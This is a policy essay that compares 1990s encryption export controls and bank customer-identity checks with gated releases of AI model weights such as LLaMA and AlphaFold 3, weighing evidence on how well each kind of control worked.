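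Developers soon turned software of this kind into products. In November 1996 an Israeli company announced SecureScape, which it said would give foreign users of Netscape's browser encryption as strong as Americans had (Farber, 1996, *Strong Encryption for International Versions of Netscape*). By October 1997, McKay was offering another add-on that restored strong encryption to the export version (McKay, 1997, *Fortify for Netscape*).

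These add-ons appealed to users even though the American browser was available on a foreign server, because many users probably did not know about the illicit copies, and a bank or large company would have had good reason to avoid them. According to a 1998 report by an advisory committee to the US government, the German company Brokat broke into internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could obtain in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. It later won half of the European market. Those banks bought a lawful substitute instead of using a smuggled browser. This suggests that the controls were much better at stopping law-abiding institutions than individuals willing to ignore them, which is a poor result for a policy that officials defended by pointing to terrorists and criminals.

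### Approving organisations instead

In 1997 the Commerce Department began to approve particular customers. In May Pretty Good Privacy (1997), the company Zimmermann had founded, received permission to export 128-bit software to the overseas offices of the largest American companies. In June Netscape (1997) received permission to export a browser with 128-bit encryption for use with certified applications. In July Commerce approved a plan by VeriSign to issue the digital certificates that approved organisations needed (reported in Farber, 1997, *VeriSign Gets Commerce Dept OK For Issuance Of 128-Bit IDs*).

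Under this arrangement, Netscape shipped strong ciphers to everyone but left them switched off. The browser turned them on only when it connected to a website that had a special certificate. Commerce no longer had to worry about who was using the browser, because VeriSign vetted the organisation running the website. This was much easier than checking millions of individuals. VeriSign could also, in principle, refuse to renew a certificate, whereas nobody could take back a downloaded program.

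The scheme was narrow at first. McKay wrote in October 1997 that outside the United States only certified banks could apply, and that nobody had yet announced an approval. A human rights group or a small shop in another country could not have qualified under those terms. Like any restriction that runs on the user's own machine, the scheme could also be bypassed. The strong ciphers were already in the program, and add-ons such as Fortify provided strong encryption on connections to any site that supported it.

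The 1996 rule let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they committed to key recovery, which lets officials with legal authority read encrypted data without the user's knowledge or cooperation. Companies had to show progress every six months to renew their eligibility. According to the advisory committee's 1998 report, the emphasis on key recovery damaged trust in American products, because foreign governments and competitors told customers that all American products contained a back door.

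### Counting the substitutes

The best survey of foreign alternatives is *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), by researchers at George Washington University and a security company. They found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997. Britain led with 139, followed by Germany with 104. At least 167 products used ciphers they classed as strong, and they judged foreign and American products comparable in quality on average.

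These figures show that a foreign buyer could find strong encryption in 1999. They are much weaker evidence of what people used, because a program with ten customers counts the same as one with ten million. Only about a fifth of the products were in the strong group. Americans for Computer Privacy, a lobby group that opposed the controls, paid for part of the work. The researchers found products through web searches and a public call for information, so they probably missed some, which would make 805 too low.

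Hoffman and colleagues also quote a 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), which had no obvious interest in exaggerating the harm. The study found that American companies still dominated the world software market, and that the controls may have discouraged them from improving the security of general-purpose programs. The second finding may matter more than the 805 products, because most people use whatever security comes with their software.

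### Bernstein, Junger and Karn

Three Americans challenged the controls in court as a restriction on free speech. None of the cases ended in a final ruling from a higher court on whether the government could require a licence to publish encryption software.

Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department for permission to export a textbook, *Applied Cryptography*, and a disk containing source code from the book. The department allowed the book but refused the disk. In 1996 a federal judge in Washington dismissed Karn's suit, holding that courts could not review the disk's classification and that the export control was constitutional because it was aimed at the code's function rather than its content. The appeals court sent the case back in 1997 because the Commerce Department had taken over the controls.

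Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program he had written as a graduate student at Berkeley. A district judge in California held that source code is speech, and ruled against the State Department's licensing system in 1996 and the Commerce Department's in 1997. In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit agreed by two votes to one. It reasoned that programmers use source code to communicate ideas, and that officials had almost unlimited discretion over what programmers could publish, with no firm deadline for decisions and no proper review by a court. The judgment never became settled law because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case with a larger panel, and the government changed its rules before the rehearing.

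Junger, the professor whose application Netscape's server had rejected, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law. An Ohio judge ruled for the government in 1998, reasoning that encryption software mainly performs a function. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed that ruling and held that the First Amendment protects source code. It did not strike down the controls, but told the lower court to reconsider the case under the new rules.

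The cases concerned code that people write and read, so it is unclear how much they would help a developer who wants to publish model weights.

### What changed in 2000

The government announced in September 1999 that it would simplify the controls, and the new rule took effect on 14 January 2000. By then committees in both houses of Congress had approved encryption bills, but neither bill went further, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. The new rule exempted publicly available source code and retail products from the requirement to screen downloads by address (Federal Register, 2000). In October 2000 another rule in the Federal Register extended this exemption to free compiled programs. The Federal Register's *Revisions and Clarifications to Encryption Controls in the Export Administration Regulations* (2002) widened the lighter rules for mass-market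 products.

Netscape soon offered its 128-bit browser around the world in 23 languages, as InternetNews reported in *Netscape Goes International with Strong-Encryption Browser*. For three and a half years, the law had required Netscape's download form for Americans.

The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) describes the controls that remained: review of products before sale, reports after export, and licences for some sales to foreign governments, armed forces and "nations of concern". BIS still requires exporters of certain encryption products to report their sales twice a year, and its rules still include an address check for some of these products. In 1997 a site had to establish that a computer was in the United States before sending it anything, whereas the later check looks for addresses belonging to foreign governments. Because the later check refuses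 only a few suspect recipients, it wrongly excludes far fewer people but is easier to evade.

A restricted version of a technology can remain a security risk long after the reason for it has gone, as the weak export ciphers did. In 2015 researchers published two attacks on secure web connections, FREAK and Logjam. Many servers still accepted the export-grade option of the 1990s, in which the browser and server agree on a secret using 512-bit numbers. (These are a different kind of key from the 128-bit ones and must be much longer to be equally safe.) An attacker positioned between the browser and server could trick them into using that option even though both supported something stronger, and then break the encryption with hired or university computers. The victims included Americans, whose security the export limits were never meant to weaken.

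### Did the controls fail?

The evidence supports the common view that controlling software is futile if the aim was to deny strong encryption to determined people abroad. PGP reached foreign users almost immediately, MIT's form delayed their access to a new version by about two weeks at most, and a competent programmer could write a substitute from public documents.

The controls look more effective if the aim was to keep most foreign communications easy to read. An ordinary person in Germany or Brazil who downloaded a browser in 1998 got the weak version and probably never thought about it. Browsers kept such weak defaults until 2000. These defaults greatly help an intelligence agency that collects messages in bulk, even if every serious spy uses PGP, and some criminals use default settings too. The controls also affected Americans, because some companies sold only export-strength products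 and others may have left out security features.

Cost, inconvenience and indifference must also explain a large part of the delay in adopting encryption. Ten years after PGP's release, and more than a year after the liberalisation, Zimmermann wrote that PGP was still about the only way anyone encrypted email. Most web pages travelled without encryption for over a decade after 2000. How much the controls added to the delay can only be guessed, but it seems safe to say that they held back strong encryption in browsers by some years, given how quickly Netscape released its strong version once it was allowed to.

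It is unknown whether the controls reduced misuse. The government never published an account of crimes or attacks that they helped prevent, and any intelligence benefits remain secret. The harms are easier to see, since the people left with weak encryption included every foreign customer who typed a credit card number into the export version of a browser. The address checks did more harm than good on the public evidence, but that evidence leaves out most of what the NSA would have counted as a success.

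Small obstacles worked fairly well on people who accepted the default, but hardly at all on people who wanted strong cryptography and did not mind breaking a rule. The usefulness of identity checks therefore depends partly on whether the danger comes from many casual people or a few determined ones.

### Ciphers and weights

Model weights resemble encryption software in that a single leaked copy can supply everyone. Their much larger size offers little protection. PGP fitted on a floppy disk and in a book. Printing the 405 billion weights of Llama 3.1 405B, at two characters each and 3,000 characters a page, would fill about 300,000 books of 900 pages, so paper is not a practical way to export a large model. But sending the same weights over a 100-megabit internet connection takes about nine hours.

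AI model weights are far harder to replace than encryption software, provided no copy leaks. Zimmermann wrote the first PGP in about half a year, and Young wrote SSLeay from a specification alone. A reader cannot reconstruct a model's weights from a published description and has to train a new model instead. Few organisations have the money, data and expertise to train a leading one. An export control on weights is therefore more likely to hold back substitutes than the controls on encryption were.

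Training also depends on chips, physical goods that customs officers can at least try to stop. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three quarters of the world's AI computing clusters by performance and China about 15%. In 1999, by contrast, firms in 35 foreign countries were making encryption products, some of them very small. A government that wants to limit who can build leading models faces only a few foreign competitors, though the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open-weight model in January 2025 despite US chip restrictions.

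Gomes nonetheless reaches a conclusion close to that of critics of the encryption controls. Gomes argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative pushes users towards informal channels and foreign suppliers, where nobody can monitor them. Brokat's success with European banks fits that prediction. But it depends on suppliers being able to produce something nearly as good, and very few can do that for the most capable models.

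PGP ran on an ordinary computer in 1994. A very large AI model needs far more hardware, so governments and cloud companies have a second chance to intervene after a leak by restricting access to that hardware. This helps much less with compact models.

Encryption software and AI models also age differently. A copy of PGP with a 128-bit key was as good in 2000 as in 1994, so a leak gave its recipients lasting protection. A leaked model falls behind newer ones, so a control that delays access by a year may preserve a real lead. Such a control helps less when the concern is a fixed ability, such as guiding a novice through making a weapon, because a model with that ability remains dangerous after better ones appear.

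## Customer checks in banks and what they achieve

Banks must keep checking a customer for as long as the account is open, whereas an American website offering encryption software in 1997 checked each visitor once, before the download. Governments nearly everywhere now require these continuing checks, and researchers have had decades to study the results. The results are poor, though better than the most quoted figures suggest.

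### How a bank checks a customer

The G7 countries founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering, which means making the proceeds of crime look like legitimate income. FATF writes the international standards, governments turn them into national law, and banks carry out most of the checks.

Suppose a furniture importer applies for an account. The bank identifies the company from its registration papers and the applicant from a passport, and checks both names against sanctions lists. It then looks for the beneficial owner, the individual who ultimately owns or controls the company. Many countries set the threshold at 25% of the shares and count indirect holdings. If a holding company owns 60% of the importer and a woman owns half of the holding company, her share is 30% and the bank has to identify her. Five partners with 20% each would all fall below the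 threshold, so the bank must also ask who runs the company.

Next, the bank rates the customer's risk. Under FATF's risk-based approach, it should check customers more closely if their country, business or ownership suggests a danger of crime. The bank also records how the importer expects to use the account, such as receiving $50,000 a month from shops and paying factories in Vietnam. If $900,000 arrives from an unknown consultancy, the bank's software flags the payment and an employee investigates.

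A bank employee who cannot explain a payment files a suspicious activity report with a national agency, which in the United States is FinCEN, part of the Treasury. The bank generally may not tell the customer about the report. According to *Europe struggles to tackle money laundering*, a summary of Europol findings by the law firm Beltrami and Company, EU agencies received almost a million reports in 2014, and investigators followed up only about 10% of such reports.

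Banks check their customers because the penalties for failing to do so are large. The University of Maryland's *Banks' Efforts to Curb Money Laundering Fail Abysmally, Says UMD Criminologist* describes how TD Bank agreed in 2024 to pay $3 billion after drug traffickers and other criminals moved money through its accounts. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance paid $4.3 billion. But Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025) notes that such fines seem to raise banks' share prices, if they have any effect on them at all. Handling criminals' money can be very profitable, so banks have a conflict of interest when they have to police their own customers.

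### Shopping for a shell company

A shell company exists legally but has no real business. Most have lawful uses, but a criminal can also use one to hold a bank account in the company's name, and the police cannot identify the owner if nobody recorded who it was. FATF's standards therefore call for company-formation agents, the firms that set up and sell these companies, to obtain proof of identity from their customers.

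Findley, Nielson and Sharman, in *Global Shell Games*, tested whether agents who set up companies ask for identity documents. They posed as 21 invented consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 agents in 182 countries. In 22% of the replies, the agent asked for no identity document. In another 26%, the agent asked for something weaker than the researchers' standard, a certified copy of a passport or similar document. The headline figure of 48% combines both groups, which is a little unfair to agents who wanted an ordinary passport scan. One American agent offered an anonymous company "for an extra $25" to a customer whose profile suggested terrorist financing.

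The researchers varied the customer at random. Some of the consultants came from rich countries with little corruption. Others came from countries such as Uzbekistan and worked in government procurement, or came from countries such as Yemen and worked for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia. These were the results outside the separate American sample:

| Customer's profile | Emails with no reply | Emails that led to an offer without any identity check | Average approaches needed for such an offer | Replies that demanded certified documents |
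|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 45% | 8.7% | 11.5 | 34% |
| Corruption risk | 54% | 8.9% | 11.3 | 33% |
| Terrorist-financing risk | 58% | 5.4% | 18.5 | 37% |

Agents replied less often to the riskier customers, but those who did reply were hardly any stricter with them. Most of the agents who never replied probably answer no such emails from anyone, since about nine in ten of them also ignored a later message that simply asked whether they were still in business. But the lower reply rate for riskier customers very likely does reflect some screening, because the researchers assigned the customer profiles at random.

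That screening would barely hinder a determined buyer, who can keep trying after a refusal and needs only one careless agent. If each approach has a 5.4% chance of success, independently of the others, someone who writes to 50 agents has a 94% chance of getting at least one offer.

Agents in tax havens checked customers' identity much more reliably than agents in rich countries. A buyer had to make about 25 approaches in the havens to be offered a company without identification, compared with 12 in developing countries and fewer than 8 in developed ones. No agent in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas made such an offer. Findley and colleagues credit the licensing and inspection of agents, which the United States did not require. Reminding agents of FATF's rules did not clearly change how many broke them, but mentioning the US tax authority to American agents did. Enforcement therefore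 seems to matter more than the check itself.

A second round of the experiment, in 2020 and 2021, found no progress. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that 10% of approaches led to an offer that required no identification, compared with 8.7% in the first round. The agents were not all the same in both rounds, so the small rise may mean nothing, but a decade of new laws should have pushed the figure down. Some of those laws created public registers of owners without requiring proof, and Britain's register listed a Mr Jesus Christ living in "Heaven".

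Britain and the United States have since moved in opposite directions. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from a new requirement to tell the government who owns them. In November 2025 Britain began requiring new company directors to verify their identity.

### Banks and false identities

Banks are supervised more closely than formation agents, so one would expect them to judge risk better. In a later experiment, reported in *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) set up real shell companies and sent more than 15,000 emails asking 5,000 internationally connected banks to open accounts for them. They registered the companies in places with very different reputations, including New Zealand, the Seychelles, Papua New Guinea and Pakistan, and varied each company's stated revenue from $500,000 to $30 million.

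Banks responded only slightly to risk, and revenue made no significant difference to their responses. ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, reports in *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) that banks tended to turn away the most alarming customers rather than question them more closely. About a third of the replies asking for identification did not specify that it had to be the real owner's, so any employee's passport might have been enough.

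The researchers attribute this to large organisations following scripts. A clerk with a checklist collects the same papers from everybody, even when the rules call for judgement. Findley and colleagues recount that Britain's financial regulator found something similar in 2011. More than half the banks it surveyed had skipped the extra checks on high-risk customers, and some explained that the customers were "very nice".

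These findings cover only the first exchange of emails. A bank that offered an account might have asked harder questions before opening it, and the experiment could not show what later monitoring would have caught. The companies were also harmless, so accepting one after a proper investigation would not have been a mistake, but a bank that never asks who owns a company cannot find out whether the owner is a criminal.

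Applicants can also present a false identity, either by using another person's documents or by combining real and invented details into a synthetic identity. In November 2024 FinCEN warned that criminals were using generative AI to alter or create identity documents and photographs, and that some had opened accounts this way. Banks had reported more such attempts since 2023. These reports exclude any forgeries that banks never noticed.

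Bank checks can fail even without a clever forgery. In July 2025 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined the online bank Monzo about £21 million, partly because it had accepted customers who gave obviously implausible addresses, including well-known London landmarks. Comparing the addresses with a map would have caught some of these. Netscape's server, despite its faults, was already comparing postcodes with area codes in 1996. Monzo had also signed up more than 34,000 high-risk customers after the regulator had told it to stop.

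### A tenth of one per cent

The worst figures are for the share of criminal money that authorities intercept. *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking* (2011), from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), puts it below 1%. OCCRP's *Criminals May Have Laundered Almost 3% of Global GDP* gives the UNODC report's more exact figure as about 0.2%. Europol's *Criminal Asset Recovery in the EU* gives higher figures, with authorities freezing 2.2% of the estimated proceeds of crime between 2010 and 2014 and finally confiscating 1.1%.

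The lowest estimate comes from Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, which calculates that authorities recover about 0.1% of criminal funds, or about $3 billion a year out of about $3 trillion. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes this calculation. Pol compares the amount recovered with what businesses spend on compliance, which is more than $300 billion, or roughly 100 times as much.

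None of these figures deserves much confidence. Criminals do not report their income, so the totals are guesses. Public Accountant's *How effective is AML regulation at reducing money laundering?* traces the most popular guess, that launderers handle 2% to 5% of world GDP, to the International Monetary Fund in 1998. UNODC's estimate for 2009 was 2.7%, or $1.6 trillion, according to UN News (2011). Global Initiative (2011) advised readers to treat the money totals in UNODC's report with caution. The sums recovered are uncertain too. Europol received figures on frozen assets from 21 national offices but estimates of confiscated assets from only 15, and it took its total of €110 billion a year from other researchers. Pol concedes that the data are poorly validated and that the findings cannot be definitive.

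El Khoury (2026) nonetheless argues in *Dirty Money and Policy Gaps*, a book review in the IMF's magazine, that laundering has not meaningfully declined, since its scale remains broadly consistent with the old range of 2% to 5% of global GDP. That is weak evidence that the checks have failed, because laundering could have halved and stayed within that range, and the estimate has persisted in large part because people keep repeating it.

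Even accurate interception rates would be a poor measure of customer checks, because they leave out the money that the checks deter. Suppose criminals would put $100 billion through banks if nobody checked. If the checks keep $30 billion out and the police seize $1 billion of the rest, the interception rate is 1.4%, although the system has kept out or caught 31% of the $100 billion. The rate also leaves out convictions that rely on bank records after the money has gone.

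KYC is easier to defend than its critics sometimes allow. A launderer who has to pay a lawyer, recruit a front man and buy a shell company spends more and involves more people who might talk. An investigator who already suspects someone can use the bank's records to find accounts, associates and dates. *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* (Nazzari and Reuter, 2025) supports this second point with evidence that the system helps enforce the law against criminal enterprises. Global Anticorruption Blog's summary of the review mentions investigators of drug trafficking and people smuggling who used suspicious transaction reports.

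The same review offers much less support for the idea that the checks deter laundering. If they seriously obstructed launderers, laundering should have become harder or more expensive, but Nazzari and Reuter found no evidence of either. Looking for those changes seems a better test than the interception rate, because it would account for money that never reached a bank.

### Drug money in Colombia

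The best evidence that the rules can change where criminals put their money comes from Colombia, where the government ordered banks in 2008 to adopt a new system for managing money-laundering risk. *Drug money and bank lending* (Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams, 2026) compared municipalities that had seen large cocaine seizures before the change with those that had seen few. If banks had begun to refuse drug money, deposits in the first group should have fallen relative to those in the second.

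In the working-paper version, Slutzky and colleagues estimate that deposit growth fell by 1.2 percentage points, or 12.4% of the average before the new rules, for each standard deviation (a measure of how much the municipalities differed) of exposure to the drug trade. The decline became noticeable only after 18 months, when prosecutors began to receive many more laundering cases. Colombia's regulator had already asked banks to introduce "know your customer" procedures in 1996, yet in 2005 the country's financial intelligence unit received only 36 reports that could start an investigation. As with the formation agents, behaviour seems to have changed in response to enforcement rather than the text of the rules.

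Comparing municipalities removes the effect of nationwide events, such as a recession, but not of other changes that happened mainly in drug-trafficking areas at the same time, such as a police campaign. Even so, the delay before prosecutions rose makes the banking rules a plausible cause.

Keeping money out of a bank also does not necessarily prevent crime, since traffickers can hold cash, buy property or bank elsewhere. In *Dark Banking?*, Aldama-Navarrete found that after Mexico elected a "law-and-order" government, deposits flowed into US bank branches along the border. Colombia remained the world's largest cocaine producer, with estimated output of 1,379 tonnes in 2017.

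*No Country for Dirty Money?* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025) studied the effect of FATF's assessments of national systems. The assessments raised detection of money laundering by 31%, but had no measurable effect on drug trafficking, human trafficking or fraud. Crime statistics are poor and might not show a modest reduction. Still, there is little evidence that KYC reduces the underlying crimes, though there is a fair case that it helps investigators.

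The Colombian rules also hurt people with no connection to the drug trade. Banks that lost deposits in trafficking areas lent less elsewhere. For small firms that depended on those banks, one standard deviation of exposure meant a 9.3% larger fall in sales and a 24.3% larger fall in borrowing. Slutzky and colleagues found fewer firms and slower employment growth in the affected municipalities, so the lost sales had not simply gone to competitors.

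### Honest customers without accounts

Banks harm customers more directly when they refuse or drop them, a practice known as de-risking. This can happen even when the bank thinks the customer is almost certainly honest. If an account earns $100 a year and a thorough review costs $300, closing the account saves the bank money and avoids the small chance of a large fine. An honest customer is then left without the account and often cannot learn why.

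Migrants may lack the documents a bank accepts, and the companies they use to send money home may lose their own bank accounts. In 2013 Barclays decided to stop serving many money-transfer companies, including Dahabshiil, the largest one operating in Somalia. Dahabshiil won a court order in London that delayed the closure of its account. In March 2025 the US Treasury told money-service businesses in parts of California and Texas near the Mexican border to report cash transactions above $200, instead of the usual $10,000. A lawyer for some of these businesses told the University of Maryland that they were losing customers.

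Charities that work in conflict zones have similar trouble, because banks rate the places that most need aid as the riskiest. In a 2017 survey by the Charity & Security Network, an American group, about two-thirds of US non-profits working abroad reported difficulties with banks, such as delayed transfers.

Whole countries can lose access to international payments when large banks end correspondent relationships, under which they make those payments for smaller banks abroad. The Bank for International Settlements counted about a fifth fewer active correspondent banks in 2018 than in 2011. Low profits explain part of that decline, so KYC is not the only cause. According to the Global Anticorruption Blog, South Sudan has struggled to obtain international finance because it cannot meet FATF's recommendations.

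The European Union's Payment Accounts Directive of 2014 gives any individual legally resident in the EU the right to a basic bank account, with which they can receive money, pay bills and withdraw cash. The right extends to homeless people, asylum seekers, and people without a residence permit whom the state cannot deport. Banks may not discriminate by nationality or place of residence. They must still refuse an account that would break money-laundering law, but they normally have to give the applicant the reason in writing and explain how to complain.

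This is a sensible compromise because it lets a bank limit the service instead of refusing the person, and a basic account with no overdraft exposes the bank to less risk than a full one. However, it covers only consumers, not charities, money-transfer companies or foreign banks.

The American response has focused instead on complaints that banks closed accounts for political reasons. In August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on "fair banking" that told regulators to stop using "reputation risk" as a ground for criticising banks, and to look for banks that had refused customers because of their politics, religion or lawful business. The order did not create a general right to an account or remove the duty to check customers, so a bank can still drop a migrant or a charity if it considers the money-laundering risk too high. It may therefore help customers refused because of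 their trade, such as gun dealers, more than those refused over laundering risk, such as Somali shopkeepers.

### What AI providers could copy

An AI provider could adopt much of this procedure, and some have begun to ask certain users for identity documents. How much a provider can adopt depends on whether the model stays on its servers.

| What a bank does | Hosted model | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
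| Identifies the customer | Possible | Possible, before the download |
| Finds a company's real owners | Possible | Possible, before the download |
| Rates the customer's risk | Possible, with little past misuse to learn from | The same, but only once |
| Monitors activity | Possible, by logging and screening requests | Not possible on the user's own machine |
| Reports suspicions | Possible, if an agency will receive and use the reports | Mostly limited to suspicious applications |
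| Closes the account | Possible | Cannot remove the copy |
| Answers to a regulator for poor checks | Requires a law and inspections | Requires a law and inspections |

The case for know-your-customer (KYC) checks in finance depends largely on conditions that downloaded weights don't meet. A record of who applied could still help if a recipient leaked the weights and the developer could tell whose copy it was.

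Providers of hosted models can adapt banks' monitoring, but with some difficulty. A bank looks at amounts, dates and counterparties, whereas an AI provider may have to read what users write. This intrudes more on privacy, and the text can be harder to interpret, since a security engineer and a burglar may ask similar questions about a lock. A bank also has many chances to notice a launderer, who usually has to move money repeatedly, while someone seeking dangerous information from a model may need only a few answers. Courts can sometimes freeze stolen money, but nobody can take back an answer that a user has read. AI providers would therefore have to stop more misuse before it happens, rather than rely on investigating it afterwards.

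AI providers have one advantage over banks in that only a few companies offer the most capable closed models. A company that one bank refuses can apply to thousands of others offering much the same service, and the shell-company experiment showed how easily a persistent customer finds the weakest checks. If all the providers of the most capable closed models checked properly, a refused applicant would have no equivalent alternative, at least until an open-weight model caught up. The advantage disappears if resellers or cloud companies provide the same models with looser checks, because refused applicants could go to them, just as persistent customers can find a careless formation agent.

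The banks' record also gives regulators reason to test providers' checks by sending in invented applicants, as Findley and colleagues did, rather than by inspecting written policies. The test should include legitimate applicants with unusual documents as well as suspicious applicants, because a provider that refuses everyone from a poor country would score very well on the suspicious ones alone.

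Like banks, providers will be tempted to drop customers who cost more to review than they bring in, such as an independent researcher in Nairobi who pays $20 a month. One possible remedy, modeled on the European basic account, is to guarantee nearly everyone a limited service and keep the demanding checks for riskier features. This would work only for a hosted model, where the provider can switch individual abilities on and off for each user.

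## Weights given on application: LLaMA and AlphaFold 3

In 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of LLaMA, and in 2024 Google DeepMind did the same for AlphaFold 3. Neither company could monitor what recipients did with the weights, so both relied almost entirely on the application process. LLaMA's weights leaked within a week. Other groups used the published description of AlphaFold 3 to train models of similar quality and let anyone download them.

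### Who could have LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the company wanted to help researchers who lacked the computing power to study larger models. It would consider applications case by case from academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial laboratories. The licence ruled out commercial use. Meta said it imposed these limits "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

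Meta required applicants to give an email address and vetted them before letting them download the files, according to a New York Times article republished by the NZ Herald. Kadrey, Silverman and Golden (2023), who sued Meta over its use of their books as training data, said in *Complaint* that the company had not disclosed its vetting criteria, the recipients' names or whether it had followed its own rules.

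The number of people Meta turned away is also unclear. The New York Times (2023) reported that the company released LLaMA to 4,000 outside researchers and soon had more than 100,000 requests. The 4,000 may have been only the first group, so the approval rate may have been higher than 4%. Some of the other applicants were probably hobbyists or companies that did not qualify. But if even one in twenty was a genuine researcher who never got an answer, Meta wrongly excluded several thousand people.

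Meta could have afforded to check every applicant properly. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* gives costs for a similar task, checking whether DNA suppliers' customers are legitimate. Each check cost $14.04 by hand, and $1.18 when an AI model gathered the information and a person reviewed it. At those rates, 100,000 checks would cost about $1.4 million or $118,000. Meta could not have used the cheaper method in early 2023, but even $1.4 million is small for a company of its size.

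Meta had less reason than a bank to vet applicants strictly, since no regulator would fine it for approving the wrong researcher. Wide distribution also suited its strategy. Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, told The New York Times that "the platform that will win will be the open one". Meta's legal and policy staff had opposed the release, warning that people with bad intentions might get the technology and that Meta would be blamed. The company's interest in wide distribution is not evidence that it wanted a leak.

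### The leak and the takedowns

On 3 March 2023, one week after the announcement, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* reported that an engineer compared the leaked files with the official ones and found that they matched. Meta would not tell The Verge where the leak came from and said only that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process".

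It is therefore unclear whether better vetting would have prevented the leak. It might have caught someone who lied to get approved. But a passport check and a call to the university would not have stopped a real researcher who thought the model should be public, and any one of the thousands of recipients could have leaked it.

The link spread quickly. According to CyberScoop, somebody proposed adding it to the model's page on GitHub, the code-sharing site where Meta had published the accompanying software. Meta responded with takedown requests. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* found one user's GitHub repository offline a few days after the leak. Later in March, Meta sent GitHub a notice about llama-dl, a tool for downloading the leaked files. In it, Meta (2023) asserted that it owned the copyright or other exclusive rights in LLaMA.

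Takedown notices do little to stop a torrent, and Kadrey and colleagues wrote in July that the models were still circulating. The notices' legal basis was also uncertain, since copyright may not protect weights. Kadrey and colleagues accused Meta of falsely claiming copyright in the models, but a judge dismissed that part of their suit in November 2023.

On 6 June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They argued that Meta should have expected the leak, given the "seemingly minimal protections" around the release, and that it appeared to have done no meaningful risk assessment. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and by what criteria, and whether it had considered offering the model through an API or in a restricted environment of its own. The senators accepted that open models help research and competition, but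 thought that, for now, companies could correct and control centralised models more effectively.

### What people did with it

LLaMA's safeguards were weaker than those of the hosted chatbots. In the senators' example, LLaMA wrote a message in which the sender pretends to be someone's son and asks for money, which ChatGPT had refused to write. But LLaMA was harder to use. It had not yet been trained to hold a conversation, and running it took some technical skill. The largest version needed hardware that most people did not own, although the 13-billion-parameter version ran on a single processor that anyone could rent for a few dollars an hour.

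One security researcher predicted a wave of personalised spam and phishing. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan replied that people had been predicting malicious use of language models for some time, but no cases had been documented. The senators could point to people automating their Tinder conversations, which is a nuisance. None of this shows how much fraud the leaked model assisted, because nobody could monitor the copies. LLaMA was also weak by present standards, so the lack of a visible disaster in 2023 is little evidence of what would happen if a leading model leaked today.

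Researchers at Stanford University used LLaMA to build a chatbot called Alpaca and put it online for the public. One of them found that it would write racist material and explain how to dispose of a body. Stanford soon withdrew it, partly because of concern about misuse. Users did not need Meta's approval to try Alpaca, so a recipient can give the public access to a gated model without leaking its weights. Stanford could end that access because Alpaca ran on its servers, but Meta had no way to withdraw the LLaMA weights shared by torrent.

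In July 2023 Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for both research and commercial use, and described the 100,000 requests for the first model as a sign of "huge demand". Even without the leak, Meta's restriction to researchers would have kept models of this kind from other users for less than five months.

### A customer's employee and a foreign army

The French company Mistral AI gave a model to a smaller group of recipients, but it still leaked. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked the file, a compressed and watermarked copy of an older model. Mensch took it lightly and suggested that the uploader might credit Mistral.

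Early-access customers are businesses that a developer has dealt with before, so they should be safer than thousands of researchers who filled in a form. But checking a company does not mean checking every employee who can open its files. A watermark may help the developer identify the customer after a leak, and it gives that customer a reason to be careful next time.

Licence terms are even harder to enforce against someone in another country. In 2024 Chinese researchers, including some at the army's Academy of Military Science, described a chatbot for military intelligence work that they had built on an early Llama model. Meta's terms forbade military use, and the company said the use was unauthorised. Özcan and colleagues treat the case as evidence that what people can technically do with weights matters more than what the licence allows.

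Meta could not disable the researchers' copy and was unlikely to win a useful judgment against a Chinese military institute. Outsiders learned of the project only because the researchers published a paper about it. Still, it isn't clear that the army gained much. The model was small and already old, and Chinese companies had comparable models by then.

### Gates on Hugging Face

Most people who encounter a gated model today do so on Hugging Face. Whoever uploads a model decides whether to gate it, and can approve requests automatically or review them by hand. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues studied the site's download records with several of its staff in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). They found that users often get access just by agreeing to share their username and email address with the model's author. Some authors want more information or agreement to particular terms.

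Most of these gates are self-declarations. An email address lets an author contact users and gives a rough idea of who they are, but anyone can open a new email account in a minute.

Gating is growing but still rare. Longpre and colleagues had annotators examine 2,875 of the most downloaded models, which account for about half of all downloads on the site. Gated models made up about 3.6% of downloads in 2025, compared with almost none up to 2022. Two-thirds of those gated downloads only required users to accept conditions, while the rest also required them to share information. The figure covers only completed downloads, so it excludes people who saw the form and gave up.

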